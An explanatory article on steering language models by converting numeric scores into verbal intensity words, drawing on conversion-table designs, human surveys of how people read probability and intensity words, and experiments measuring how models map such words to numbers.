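# Steering language models by converting numeric scores into verbal intensity instructions

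## How a numeric score becomes a worded instruction

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called the prompt. People often want its output to have more or less of some quality, such as a more formal letter or a slightly simpler explanation. Steering means pushing the output toward such a quality, and the easiest way to do it is to ask. Since December 2025, ChatGPT has also had menus for adjusting its warmth, enthusiasm and use of emojis, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reported. The choices are More, Default and Less, and OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains each one. For example, choosing More for emojis means "slightly more" of them.

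There, a person picks the degree. In other systems, a program picks it based on a number, which can be a target level, a measured level, or the gap between the two. The program can print that number in the prompt or translate it into an intensity word, which is a word or short phrase that states a degree, such as "slightly" or "very". Either way, the model receives a graded instruction, which specifies how much of a quality the output should have.

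### One score, from the program to the prompt and back

Suppose a company wants its model to answer customers at a formality of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. First a program needs some way of computing formality. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested how well models rewrite texts to order, and they took an existing formula that counts parts of speech as percentages of the text:

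F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

The formula is based on the idea that informal language relies on context. For example, "She did it there" has no nouns and means little to someone who missed the conversation. Chang and colleagues applied the formula to 8,303 news stories, Reddit posts, book passages and screen synopses, then rescaled the middle 95% of the scores, from 40.4 to 69.1, to a range of 0 to 1. On that scale, a formality of 0.7 corresponds to an F of about 60.5.

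The second step is the conversion table, the rule that assigns each range of scores to one word or phrase. A simple invented one has five equal rows:

| Score | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | very informal |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | fairly informal |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | neither formal nor informal |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | fairly formal |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | very formal |

The score 0.7 falls in the fourth row, so the program inserts that row's phrase into a fixed template. In the third step, the model receives the resulting instruction and writes an answer: "Answer the customer's question below in a tone that is fairly formal." In the fourth step, a judge, which may be a person, another model or the same formula, measures how formal the answer actually is, called the realized level. If the answer has an F of 63.4, its realized level is 0.80, which is 0.10 above the company's target.

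Error enters this process at the table and again at the model's reading. "Fairly formal" stands for every score from 0.6 to 0.8. If the phrase conveys the midpoint of its row, 0.7, then a target of 0.62 has already shifted by 0.08 before the model sees anything, and no improvement in the model can undo that. The reading error is the distance from what the phrase was meant to convey to what the model wrote, here another 0.10. The two add up with their signs:

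realized − target = (conveyed − target) + (realized − conveyed)

A target of 0.62 misses by 0.18, while a target of 0.78 misses by only 0.02 because its two errors are in opposite directions. Narrower rows shrink the first error, which matters more once a program feeds scores back to the model for another try. But they also need more phrases, which the model has to tell apart.

The formula that scores formality also makes errors. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, which of two versions of a text was more formal, its choice matched the formula's 73.3% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The 0.80 is therefore a level according to one formula, and another scoring method might have scored the answer differently.

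Chang and colleagues converted the gap between a text's score and its target, instead of the target itself. Their prompts asked for "slightly" more or less formality when the gap was under 0.2 and "much" more or less when it was over 0.5, with no modifier in between. With a target of 0.7, texts at 0.45 and 0.25 both get the plain request "more formal". Since the model cannot distinguish these gaps, the researchers sorted both the targets and the results into the same ranges before grading. This is fair to the model, but it leaves most of the table's error out of their figures, and that error still affects a company that needs a score of 0.7.

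### Humanoid Agents

A working system with a published conversion table is the simulation platform that Wang, Chiu and Chiu (2023), in *Humanoid Agents*, built on ChatGPT 3.5. Simulated characters plan their days, carry out activities every fifteen minutes and talk to one another. Each character has five needs (fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy), which the program scores from 0 to 10. For fullness the conversion runs as follows:

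| Score | Words in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 4 to 10 | none |
| 3 | slightly hungry |
| 2 | hungry |
| 1 | very hungry |
| 0 | extremely hungry |

The other needs use the same modifiers with "bored", "unwell", "lonely" and "tired". The program gives the model the phrase and the character's plan for the rest of the day, and asks whether and how the plan should change. A character who is very hungry three hours before a meal might have a snack. The model then judges whether the activity met the need. If it did, the score rises by one; if not, it has a set chance of falling by one.

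Closeness between characters is scored from 0 to 30 and has a coarser table. Scores below 5 are "distant", 5 to 9 "rather close", 10 to 14 "close", and 15 or more "very close". The score rises by one point after a conversation the character enjoyed and falls by one after any other. Two characters who start at the default of 5 therefore need five good conversations before the prompt describes them as "close", and the wording stays the same while the score rises from 5 to 9.

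Wang and colleagues started characters with one need at 0, which is worded as "extremely", and compared their day with a normal one. Across eight characters, time spent on looking after their health rose by 156% on average, on rest by 56% and on eating by 35%. Socializing rose by only 12%, and time spent on fun fell by 9%, perhaps because the characters already spent 11 of their 18 waking hours on things they enjoyed. The strongest word changed behavior for some needs, but because every test started at "extremely", the experiment does not show whether "slightly hungry" leads to less eating than "very hungry".

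The researchers tested all four phrases for closeness. In the simulated world based on the television series *Friends*, conversations averaged 6.8 turns for distant characters, 7.8 and 8.2 for the next two levels of closeness, and 7.2 for very close characters. Wang and colleagues see the drop as a human pattern, since close friends can skip the polite talk. They may be right, but nobody had set a target length for "very close" conversations in advance to compare the result with.

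A conversion table can also hold whole descriptions. In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) built a virtual patient for medical training whose dominance and warmth each have five states. A scoring model rates the trainee's message, the rating shifts the odds of moving between states, and each state adds a short paragraph to the prompt. The paragraph for one of the less dominant states describes the model as "rather cautious" and easily influenced, and includes a sample sentence. The weak point is the scoring, because a wrong rating can make the program pick the wrong paragraph. GPT-4.1 mini, the scorer in their user study, matched the median rating of three human experts on 29% of test messages for warmth, and on between 7% and 10% for dominance, depending on the prompt. The experts agreed only moderately among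 themselves.

### Why designers use words, and what they give up

The usual argument for using words instead of numbers is based on the models' training data. The training mixture that *Olmo 3* (2025) documents for an open model is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic documents and 6.9% code. In that kind of text, phrases like "a bit more formal" appear with examples of what people meant by them, whereas "formality 0.7" presumably almost never does. Words are therefore a sensible first guess, but web pages are also full of star ratings, percentages and marks out of ten, so only a direct comparison can show whether words work better.

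Words also make a prompt easier to check. Someone debugging Humanoid Agents can see at once what "very hungry" should lead to. To interpret "Fullness: 1", they have to know the scale's range and which end is bad.

Unlike a temperature in degrees, a formality score of 0.7 has no meaning until somebody describes the ends of the scale. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, point out that no standard exists for the absolute intensity of a quality such as anger in a text. Designers who use numbers in prompts tend to explain them in words. The prompts in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) first explain that people who score high on openness are imaginative, curious and creative, then give the model an openness score out of some maximum. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*,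 convert in the other direction, from descriptions to numbers, by giving a model a rubric that describes behavior in five score ranges and having it rate how upset a simulated user is from 0 to 100.

Designers lose resolution when they replace numbers with words. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) had Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, set the share of working time that a team spends on innovation. Ten intensity words from "slightly" to "drastically" produced five different median settings. When the prompt stated an exact number, the model reproduced it exactly. This comparison strongly favors numbers because the number in the prompt was already in the unit of the answer, and formality has no such number to copy. Designers also lose a shared meaning, because people disagree about how much "fairly" or "considerably" is.

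### Measuring whether the words worked

Imagine a program that asks for four degrees of enthusiasm, each many times over, and averages the results:

| Phrase | Intended level | Average realized level |
|---|---|---|
| slightly enthusiastic | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| fairly enthusiastic | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| very enthusiastic | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| extremely enthusiastic | 0.8 | 0.70 |

Stronger words gave stronger outputs every time, so order preservation is perfect. Researchers usually measure it with Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces both sets of levels with their ranks and computes how well the two rankings agree. The correlation is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when ranks in one tend neither to rise nor to fall with ranks in the other.

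Here it is 1, but the levels are still wrong. Level calibration requires each phrase to produce the level it was meant to convey, and the first phrase is 0.35 too high while the last is 0.10 too low. The phrases miss by 0.175 on average. They are good enough for someone who only wants a livelier reply than the last one, but a program that needs an enthusiasm of 0.2 cannot get it from any of them. Rewriting the table with the measured levels would help for targets between 0.55 and 0.70, but not outside that range.

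Published figures for level calibration come in different units, so those from Zhou and colleagues cannot be compared directly with those from Chang and colleagues. Zhou's group had GPT-4 judge which of two responses was, for example, angrier, and converted many of these judgments into ratings with the Elo system from chess. They spaced ten target ratings evenly over a range they had chosen by inspection, then took the absolute difference between the average rating and the target at each level. Chang's group divided the distance from the target by the size of the change the prompt requested, so overshooting by 0.10 is an error of 0.4 on a request for 0.25 but 0.2 on a request for 0.5.

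Averages also don't show how much replies vary across repeated runs. A model normally chooses its words with some randomness, so the same prompt gives different answers. If the replies to each enthusiasm phrase typically vary by 0.10 around their average, a single "very enthusiastic" reply will quite often be flatter than a single "fairly enthusiastic" one, however high the rank correlation of the averages. Zhou and colleagues report a related quantity, the standard deviation across different questions at the same target, but some of that variation comes from the questions themselves.

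Compression means that several different words produce the same or nearly the same output. It can occur even when the rank correlation is high and there is no spread between runs. In Tabach's experiment, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" led to a setting of 50% in all thirty runs of each word with randomness set to zero, yet Spearman's correlation over all ten words was 0.845. The correlation stays high because the stronger words separate from the weak ones. But a designer whose scores mostly fall in the lower rows of the table would have four phrases with the same effect.

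"Calibration" also has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Level calibration concerns only how well a word matches a degree, not how often events occur. The two meanings are closest for words that state a chance, such as "unlikely" or "almost certain". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models choose such words to describe numerical likelihoods, uses "calibrated" for the match between word and number. In that study, GPT-5.4 did well at this, moving up through the likelihood words in clean steps as the underlying value rose. A model could do that flawlessly and still be a bad forecaster. For example, it might say "unlikely" whenever its own estimate is 20%, while the events happen half the time.

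## Surveys of how people read probability and intensity words

A conversion table works only if the reader takes "slightly" or "unlikely" to mean roughly what the designer meant. Psychologists, survey designers and intelligence officers tested this on people long before language models existed, mostly by showing them a word and asking for a number. Designers can use the average answers to build the table instead of guessing. The spread around those averages shows how much readers differ in how they interpret the same word.

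### Adverbs as multipliers

"Very" has no direction of its own, since a very good meal and a very bad one are at opposite ends of the scale. The psychologist Norman Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, proposed that an adverb multiplies the adjective's distance from the neutral point:

phrase = neutral + m × (adjective − neutral)

Here m is the adverb's multiplier. An m above 1 moves the phrase toward whichever end of the scale the adjective is already nearer, and an m between 0 and 1 moves it back toward neutral. The idea grew out of a study by Mosier, whose subjects rated adjectives with and without words like "extremely". Hersh and Caramazza recount that adding such a word shifted the adjective's meaning away from neutral. A multiplicative rule is stricter, because it requires an adverb to have the same m for every adjective. *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to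 Their Components* (Cliff, 1955) tested this rule on Mosier's data, and the results supported it.

A later survey provides numbers to try the formula on. At the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Earp, Fox and Kaplan (2019), in *Evaluating Qualifiers in Rating Scales*, had about 390 people online place 55 terms on a slider from 0 to 100. The median rating was 50 for "neutral" and 74 for "often", so each phrase containing "often" gives a multiplier:

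| Phrase | Median rating | Distance from 50 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| somewhat often | 63 | 13 | 0.54 |
| fairly often | 70 | 20 | 0.83 |
| pretty often | 73 | 23 | 0.96 |
| often | 74 | 24 | 1.00 |
| quite often | 80 | 30 | 1.25 |
| very often | 85 | 35 | 1.46 |

"Good" also had a median of 74, so the formula predicts 70 for "fairly good" and 85 for "very good". "Bad", at 14, is 36 points below neutral. The formula gives a plausible 20 for "fairly bad", but it gives −2.5 for "very bad", which is off the slider and lower than the ratings for "terrible" (5) and "horrible" (4). Because the formula can produce values outside the range of a 0-to-1 score, multipliers are safest for adjectives of moderate strength.

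Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, doubt that adverbs need built-in strengths. They propose that listeners infer an adverb's strength from the effort of using it, so a long or rare word such as "phenomenally" suggests that the speaker means something out of the ordinary. They had 29 people estimate the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers from descriptions with 40 different adverbs before "expensive". Longer and rarer adverbs led to higher estimates, by about 9% for each extra syllable in a word of average rarity. But length and rarity explained only 1.5% of the variation in the estimates (on a logarithmic scale). Including differences between people and between products raised this to 72%, which suggests that readers relied mostly on their own idea of what each product costs.

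### The spacing of intensity words

Questionnaire designers usually want evenly spaced answer options, so they have scaled adverbs without adjectives. In *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, Sönning (2024) combined three such studies, including a 2007 report by Bernd Rohrmann. On a scale from 0 to 10, the averages were 0.4 for "not", 1.5 for "hardly", 2.4 for "slightly", 3.5 for "somewhat" and 8.7 for "very much", with more than half the scale between the last two.

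Researchers who turn such labels back into numbers mostly space them evenly, as 0, 1, 2, 3. In a review of 4,441 linguistics publications, Sönning found a single paper with custom scores. In that paper, Serge Sharoff had raters judge how well texts fitted various genres, and scored "none or hardly at all" as 0, "slightly" as 0.5, "somewhat or partly" as 1 and "strongly or very much so" as 2. The scaling studies suggest 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 2, so Sharoff was right to space the labels unevenly, but his two middle scores were a little too high.

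Assigning words to equal steps in a program is the same mistake in reverse. In Humanoid Agents, a character is "slightly hungry" at a fullness of 3, "very hungry" at 1 and "extremely hungry" at 0. Earp and colleagues found medians of 18, 77 and 95 for the three adverbs. If readers apply those values to hunger, the two-point drop from 3 to 1 changes the meaning by 59 points, and the final one-point drop changes it by 18.

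Five other words on the same list are more evenly spaced. "Slightly" (18), "somewhat" (42), "reasonably" (59.5), "very" (77) and "extremely" (95) are between 17.5 and 24 points apart. But people disagree about each word by about as much. The standard deviations ranged from 15 to 21 points, so one person's "somewhat" is often another's "reasonably". Some of this variation is probably due to careless answers. "Not at all" had a median of 0 but the largest standard deviation of all 55 terms, 26 points, and few people can really think it means a lot. Other differences seem to be real. Mutebi, Slack and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation of verbal descriptors for response options*, studied words that patients use to report symptoms and found that readings of "somewhat" varied with age and education.

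Earp's group also compared the slider values with answers to seven earlier surveys. The words mostly kept their order, but some scales spread people's answers less evenly than the slider values suggested, and others more evenly. A word's value seemed to depend on the other options. For example, adding "extremely" to a scale that ended at "very" may have drawn people away from "very". Someone filling in a questionnaire sees all the options, but a prompt usually contains only one phrase from the conversion table, so the model has to infer the neighboring phrases.

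### Kent's scale and the first surveys of probability words

In March 1951 a US intelligence report concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

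Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to fix the vocabulary. They first picked eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the distinctions were finer than either the evidence or the reader could support. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five levels:

| Phrase | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93% | 87% to 99% |
| probable | 75% | 63% to 87% |
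| chances about even | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| probably not | 30% | 20% to 40% |
| almost certainly not | 7% | 2% to 12% |

A program could not use Kent's chart to convert every probability into words, because the chart has no phrase for some values, such as 15% or 61%. Kent called the chart's opponents the "poets", and one of them accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a false precision. He conceded their best point, that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. The CIA never adopted the chart as a standard glossary.

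In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers on 41 expressions. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers were within 10 points of the most common one. "Almost certainly" (90%), "probably" (75%) and "likely" (70%) passed easily, with 99%, 90% and 83% of analysts close to those values. "Serious possibility" failed, and the analysts' answers to it had two peaks. The policy officers consistently gave lower numbers than the analysts who wrote for them. Words for quantity, which were presented without anything to count, did worse than words for chance. Of the respondents, 47% refused to put any range on "considerable", and 40% refused for "many".

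### The Mosteller and Youtz norms

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), the usual reference for average readings, combines results for 52 expressions from 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The studies differed in their questions, instructions and context, but the averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies. Even the extreme words did not average exactly 0% or 100%, with "always" at 98%, "certain" at 95% and "never" at 1%.

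Mosteller and Youtz also found a rule of thumb for modified words. "Very" halves a word's distance from the nearer end of the scale, and negation also halves that distance but measures it from the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points below 100, then "very likely" is 15 points below 100, at 85%. "Unlikely" is 15 points above zero, at 15%, and "very unlikely" is at 7.5%. "Likely" and "unlikely" therefore add up to 85 instead of 100, and the two "very" phrases add up to 92.5. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which uses the norms as a benchmark for language models, reports that the norms give sums of 85 and 93.

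Halving also cannot go past the end of the scale, as a multiplier can. It turns Earp's "bad" (14) into a "very bad" of 7 and predicts 87 for "very often", which people put at 85.

The rule for negation is less reliable. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, likewise found positive words closer to 50% than their negative partners, except in phrases with "chance". But when Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) surveyed 809 members of the public, mostly Australians, for *Verbal probabilities*, the averages were nearly symmetric around 50%, at 75% for "likely" and 22% for "unlikely". The rule would have predicted 12.5% for "unlikely". A designer can therefore trust the published averages for the order of the words and their rough positions, but they may be off by more than ten points for a new group of readers.

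"Possible" was the exception in the norms because it meant distinctly different things to different people. Kent had already described the two meanings. In the first, it means only that something is neither certain nor ruled out, so the chance could be anything from just above 0% to just below 100%. In the second, it comes last in the series "certain, probable, possible" and means a low chance, perhaps under 20% or 40%. Kent wanted to use "possible" only in the first sense, for events whose chances nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases like "serious possibility" that express degrees of possibility.

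Petridis and colleagues report that people put "possible" at about 37% on average, but this average hides a split between answers near zero and answers near 50%. If one group means 5% and the other means 50%, the average is 37% when about 71% of people are in the second group, and nobody reads the word as 37%. Even the peak near 50% may be partly an effect of the method. The most common answer for "possibly" in Wark's survey was 50%, but he recorded a range as its midpoint, so someone who answered 10% to 90% also counted as 50%. A program that converts scores into words would do better to leave "possible" out of its table.

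### Membership functions

Most other words have a single peak, but one number still describes them poorly, since the same person may accept "likely" for 65%, 75% and 85%. In 1986, Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and colleagues introduced a fuller description called a membership function. It gives each probability a score for how well the word fits, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In the original method, people judged how well various words described various numbers.

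Wintle and colleagues used a shortcut that takes only three answers per word: the lowest probability the person would accept, the best one and the highest. Straight lines connect them in a triangle:

fit = (p − lowest) / (best − lowest), if p is between the lowest and the best

fit = (highest − p) / (highest − best), if p is between the best and the highest

Outside that range the fit is 0. For example, an invented reader answers 60, 75 and 90 for "likely" and 75, 88 and 98 for "very likely". For a chance of 80%, the fit of "likely" is 10/15, or 0.67, and that of "very likely" is 5/13, or 0.38, so "likely" is the better word. The two lines cross at about 82%, where each word has a fit of 0.54. The crossing point is a principled boundary between two rows of a conversion table. Wintle's group averaged all participants' triangles and put each boundary where the averaged curves crossed.

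With a hard boundary at the crossing, a program using this table will switch from one word to the other between 81% and 83%, even though the two words describe either chance almost equally well.

### Context and negative wording

A membership function can change with the topic. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person interprets probability words fairly consistently, that interpretations differ much more between people, and that some studies found context to matter a lot. Part of that context is the perceived base rate, which is how often the reader thinks that kind of event happens anyway. A patient who hears that a cold is "likely" in winter may think of 90%, while the same patient may think of 60% if the "likely" illness is a rare tropical infection. The reader combines the word with what they already believe, much as Bennett and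 Goodman's participants did with prices.

Severity can also affect how people read these words. Wintle and colleagues cite work showing that even weather forecasters, who learn to associate particular phrases with numbers, vary as much as other people when the context changes. Wark's analysts, however, gave nearly the same most common answers whether the words appeared in sentences or alone. Context therefore seems to shift readings by different amounts in different settings, so a designer cannot correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

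Readers interpret negative probability words less consistently than positive ones. In Wintle's main experiment, 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports, and the standard deviation of their best estimates was 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". Smithson and colleagues had earlier also found less agreement on negative wording. One explanation is that "likely" makes people think about reasons the event would happen, while "unlikely" draws their attention to the event not happening but leaves open what would happen instead. Another is that people notice events more than non-events, so they get more practice with "likely".

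*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that researchers, including Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, have compiled lists of both positive and negative phrases for high, medium and low probabilities. A speaker who thinks success has a middling chance can say positively that there is "some possibility" of it or negatively that it is "quite uncertain". The choice can tell a listener which way the speaker thinks things are moving. A conversion table based only on the size of a score doesn't capture this difference.

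### A published lexicon against a number beside the word

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has tried to fix the meanings of such words by defining them in a table in its reports. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. These ranges overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range next to each probability word. The share of best estimates outside the panel's definitions was 53% without the ranges and 41% with them.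 Estimates were generally too close to 50%. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

The table helped less. The share of participants whose whole range of acceptable values fitted the panel's definition averaged 6% across the four words without the table and 13.5% with it. Participants did pay attention to ranges in the text, and their own ranges narrowed when the researchers printed narrower ones.

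The results for negative words in this experiment may be unreliable. Without printed ranges, "unlikely" and "very unlikely" both had a median of 33%. But the researchers had rewritten four sentences to get enough negative words, which produced confusing sentences such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Some participants may have understood "unlikely" but misread the double negative.

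*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same overall pattern. Readers everywhere took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numeric ranges beside the words brought readings closer to the official meanings and made them more alike across languages.

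Wintle and colleagues then compared four formats using the US intelligence agencies' official table, in which the ranges do not overlap. They measured agreement by dividing the span shared by the reader's range and the official range by the total span the two covered. If a reader gives 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of 19 percentage points, an overlap of 53%.

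| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| word only | 32% | 59% |
| link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| range appears under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The link failed partly because many people ignored it. Only 47% opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight questions. The brackets put the range in the sentence itself, where it was hard to miss, yet 18% of best estimates still fell outside it. Those readers may not have believed the authors, or may have answered with their own view of the event.

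Another remedy is to change the table's definitions to match how readers use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new boundaries from what Americans in the international study said the four words meant in daily use. The new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were wider and less extreme than the panel's. The researchers then tested the boundaries against Australian and British readers' estimates for the climate sentences. About 40% of estimates agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the panel's own, though the sentences were unchanged. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, presented this result to the panel and urged it to adopt such boundaries and print a range with every word. Agreement was still far from complete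 because new boundaries cannot resolve readers' disagreements with each other about what a word means.

### Agreement on order and differences in action

Groups agree much more on the order of the words than on their values. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller compared the averages for seven expressions with those from an earlier study and found the same order but different numbers. Individuals are less consistent in how they order the words. In the 2009 climate experiment, 64% of participants who saw no printed ranges put at least one pair of words in the wrong order, although the double negatives probably caused some of these errors. *Pain measurement* describes a headache trial in which only about 75% of patients marked their pain on a line in the same order as the words they used for it, and 12.6% mixed up the German words for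 "mild" and "moderate".

People are better at telling intensity words apart when they see two together. When Earp asked participants directly whether "very" or "extremely" suggests more, 92% chose "extremely". However, the reader of a worded score normally sees only one word at a time.

All of these surveys record a number or a mark on a line, whereas a graded instruction is meant to affect what its reader does. Phrases that people read as equally probable can lead to different decisions. In an experiment by Teigen and Brun, described by Wintle and colleagues, people decided whether to endorse a medical treatment. Nearly three times as many endorsed it when there was "some possibility" that it would be effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given both phrases the same probability.

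## Experiments that ask models to turn a word into a number

Researchers can test how a language model interprets a degree word by asking what number the word stands for, as the surveys did with people, or by giving the model an instruction that contains the word and requires it to choose a number. Asking directly records the word's stated meaning, whereas the number the model chooses when following an instruction can depend on much more than the word.

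Work on stated meanings has mostly used probability words, because decades of human answers exist for comparison.

### Stated meanings of eleven probability words

Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama 3 8B, to large commercial ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers first asked for the likelihood of an event described by each expression, given only as a whole number from 0 to 100. Some models reversed the scale in early trials, so the researchers explained in the final prompt that 0 means the event will definitely not happen, 50 is a coin flip and 100 means it definitely will. Each model answered ten times per expression.

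The models' average answers rose in the same order as the human norms that Mosteller and Youtz compiled. Answers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were close to the human values and hardly varied between models. Answers for "possible" were the furthest from the human values, averaging about 51 against 37, and varied most between models. But 37 is a poor target, since people disagree about what the word means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) puts the human average at 42%, which would reduce the difference from 14 points to 9.

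The researchers also checked whether opposites add up to 100, as they would if "unlikely" meant exactly the chance that "likely" leaves over:

gap = average for the word + average for its opposite − 100

| Pair | Gap, people | Gap, models | Average excess per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | −2 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| very unlikely / very likely | −7 | −4.3 | 1.4 |
| improbable / probable | −16 | −8.8 | 3.6 |
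| unlikely / likely | −15 | −4.3 | 5.4 |

The last column, half the difference between the two gaps, shows how far above the human average the models rated a typical word of the pair. The models' ratings for opposites add up to closer to 100 than people's do because the models rated both words higher, so the closer sum isn't evidence of better logic.

The models rated both positive and negative words significantly higher than people did, although the paper's abstract describes this upward bias as a problem with negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable". With the first prompt, the excess was 2.1 points larger for negative words on average, but the median difference was only 0.9 points, and the two significance tests gave borderline p-values of 0.05 and 0.067. When the models also had to explain their answers, the difference was not significant. Petridis and colleagues call the difference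 suggestive. Designers can therefore expect models to read most probability words a few points high, and they have little reason to correct only the negative ones.

Even the general bias depends on which people the models are compared with. In the human norms, which date from 1990 or earlier, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85. They add up to 97 in the 2019 survey by Wintle and colleagues, and to 95.7 for the models. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a difference between two groups of human readers.

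### Asking for an explanation

The second prompt asked for the same number plus a reason of three or four sentences. This usually made each model's ten answers more alike, but it moved the models further apart from each other and did not remove the upward bias. Asking for a reason can therefore give a designer steadier readings from one model, but those readings will not necessarily be closer to what people mean.

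Sometimes the explanations made things worse. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, gave widely different numbers for "impossible". Some answers were near zero, others were 50 "given no additional context", and one was 90 because the model had reversed the scale. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, sometimes answered a different question. When asked about "almost certain", it once estimated the probability that anyone would type the prompt's odd string of quotation marks, and answered 1%.

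Several of the strongest models gave more varied numbers for "possible" when they had to explain their answers, although their numbers for other words hardly varied. The word has two meanings, and the models may have chosen between them differently from run to run. Ten answers per model were too few to check whether the answers formed two clusters, as people's answers do.

### From a number to a word and back

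A program that converts scores into words needs words from which the model can recover the original number. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for the word or short phrase that best described that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If a model converts 62 to "likely" and then "likely" to 70, the round-trip error is 8. Each model made 150 round trips, five for each of 30 random numbers.

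To judge the errors, one needs to know what a useless model and a perfect one would score. Two random numbers between 0 and 100 are 33.3 apart on average, but this is too easy a standard, because a model that ignores the phrase and always answers 50 has an average error of only 25. At the other end, even a perfectly consistent model makes some error if it uses only a few different numbers. If it has k evenly spaced numbers, each stands for a stretch of the scale 100/k wide, and a random input is on average a quarter of that width from the middle of its stretch:

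lowest possible average error = (100/k) / 4 = 25/k

| Model | Different numbers used (k) | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
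| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

The same formula gives a lowest possible error of 5 for a conversion table with five equal rows, so GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did about as well as a perfect reader of such a table. But they chose the phrases themselves, and a model can use its own phrases consistently and still misread phrases chosen by a designer.

Four small models (GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 14B) did worse than always answering 50. Petridis and colleagues then shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times to see whether random pairings would do as well. For Mistral 7B, they did about 10% of the time, so its answers may have had no connection with the original numbers. GPT-5.4 nano's answers were loosely connected with the original numbers. It chose fairly stable phrases for a given number and made most of its errors when turning the phrase back into a number.

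Within a family, larger models generally did better. GPT-5 had an error of 4.6, compared with 9.0 for the mini version and 26.8 for the nano version of GPT-5.4. Gemma 4's error fell from 20.7 in the 8B version to 7.6 in the 26B version. The experiments included only a few models from each family, so this pattern is tentative and worth checking on a designer's own model.

The lowest possible error can make a model's scale look finer than it is. A model that answers erratically produces many different numbers, which raises k and lowers that minimum. Gemma 4 8B used 20 different numbers, more than any GPT-5 model, but its choice of phrases was the least stable of all. Given the same number five times, it chose about three different phrases.

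### Earlier results and the effect of context

The figures from experiments in 2024 are mainly of historical interest because the models they used are now several generations old. The experiments' designs still matter because they put the words into sentences.

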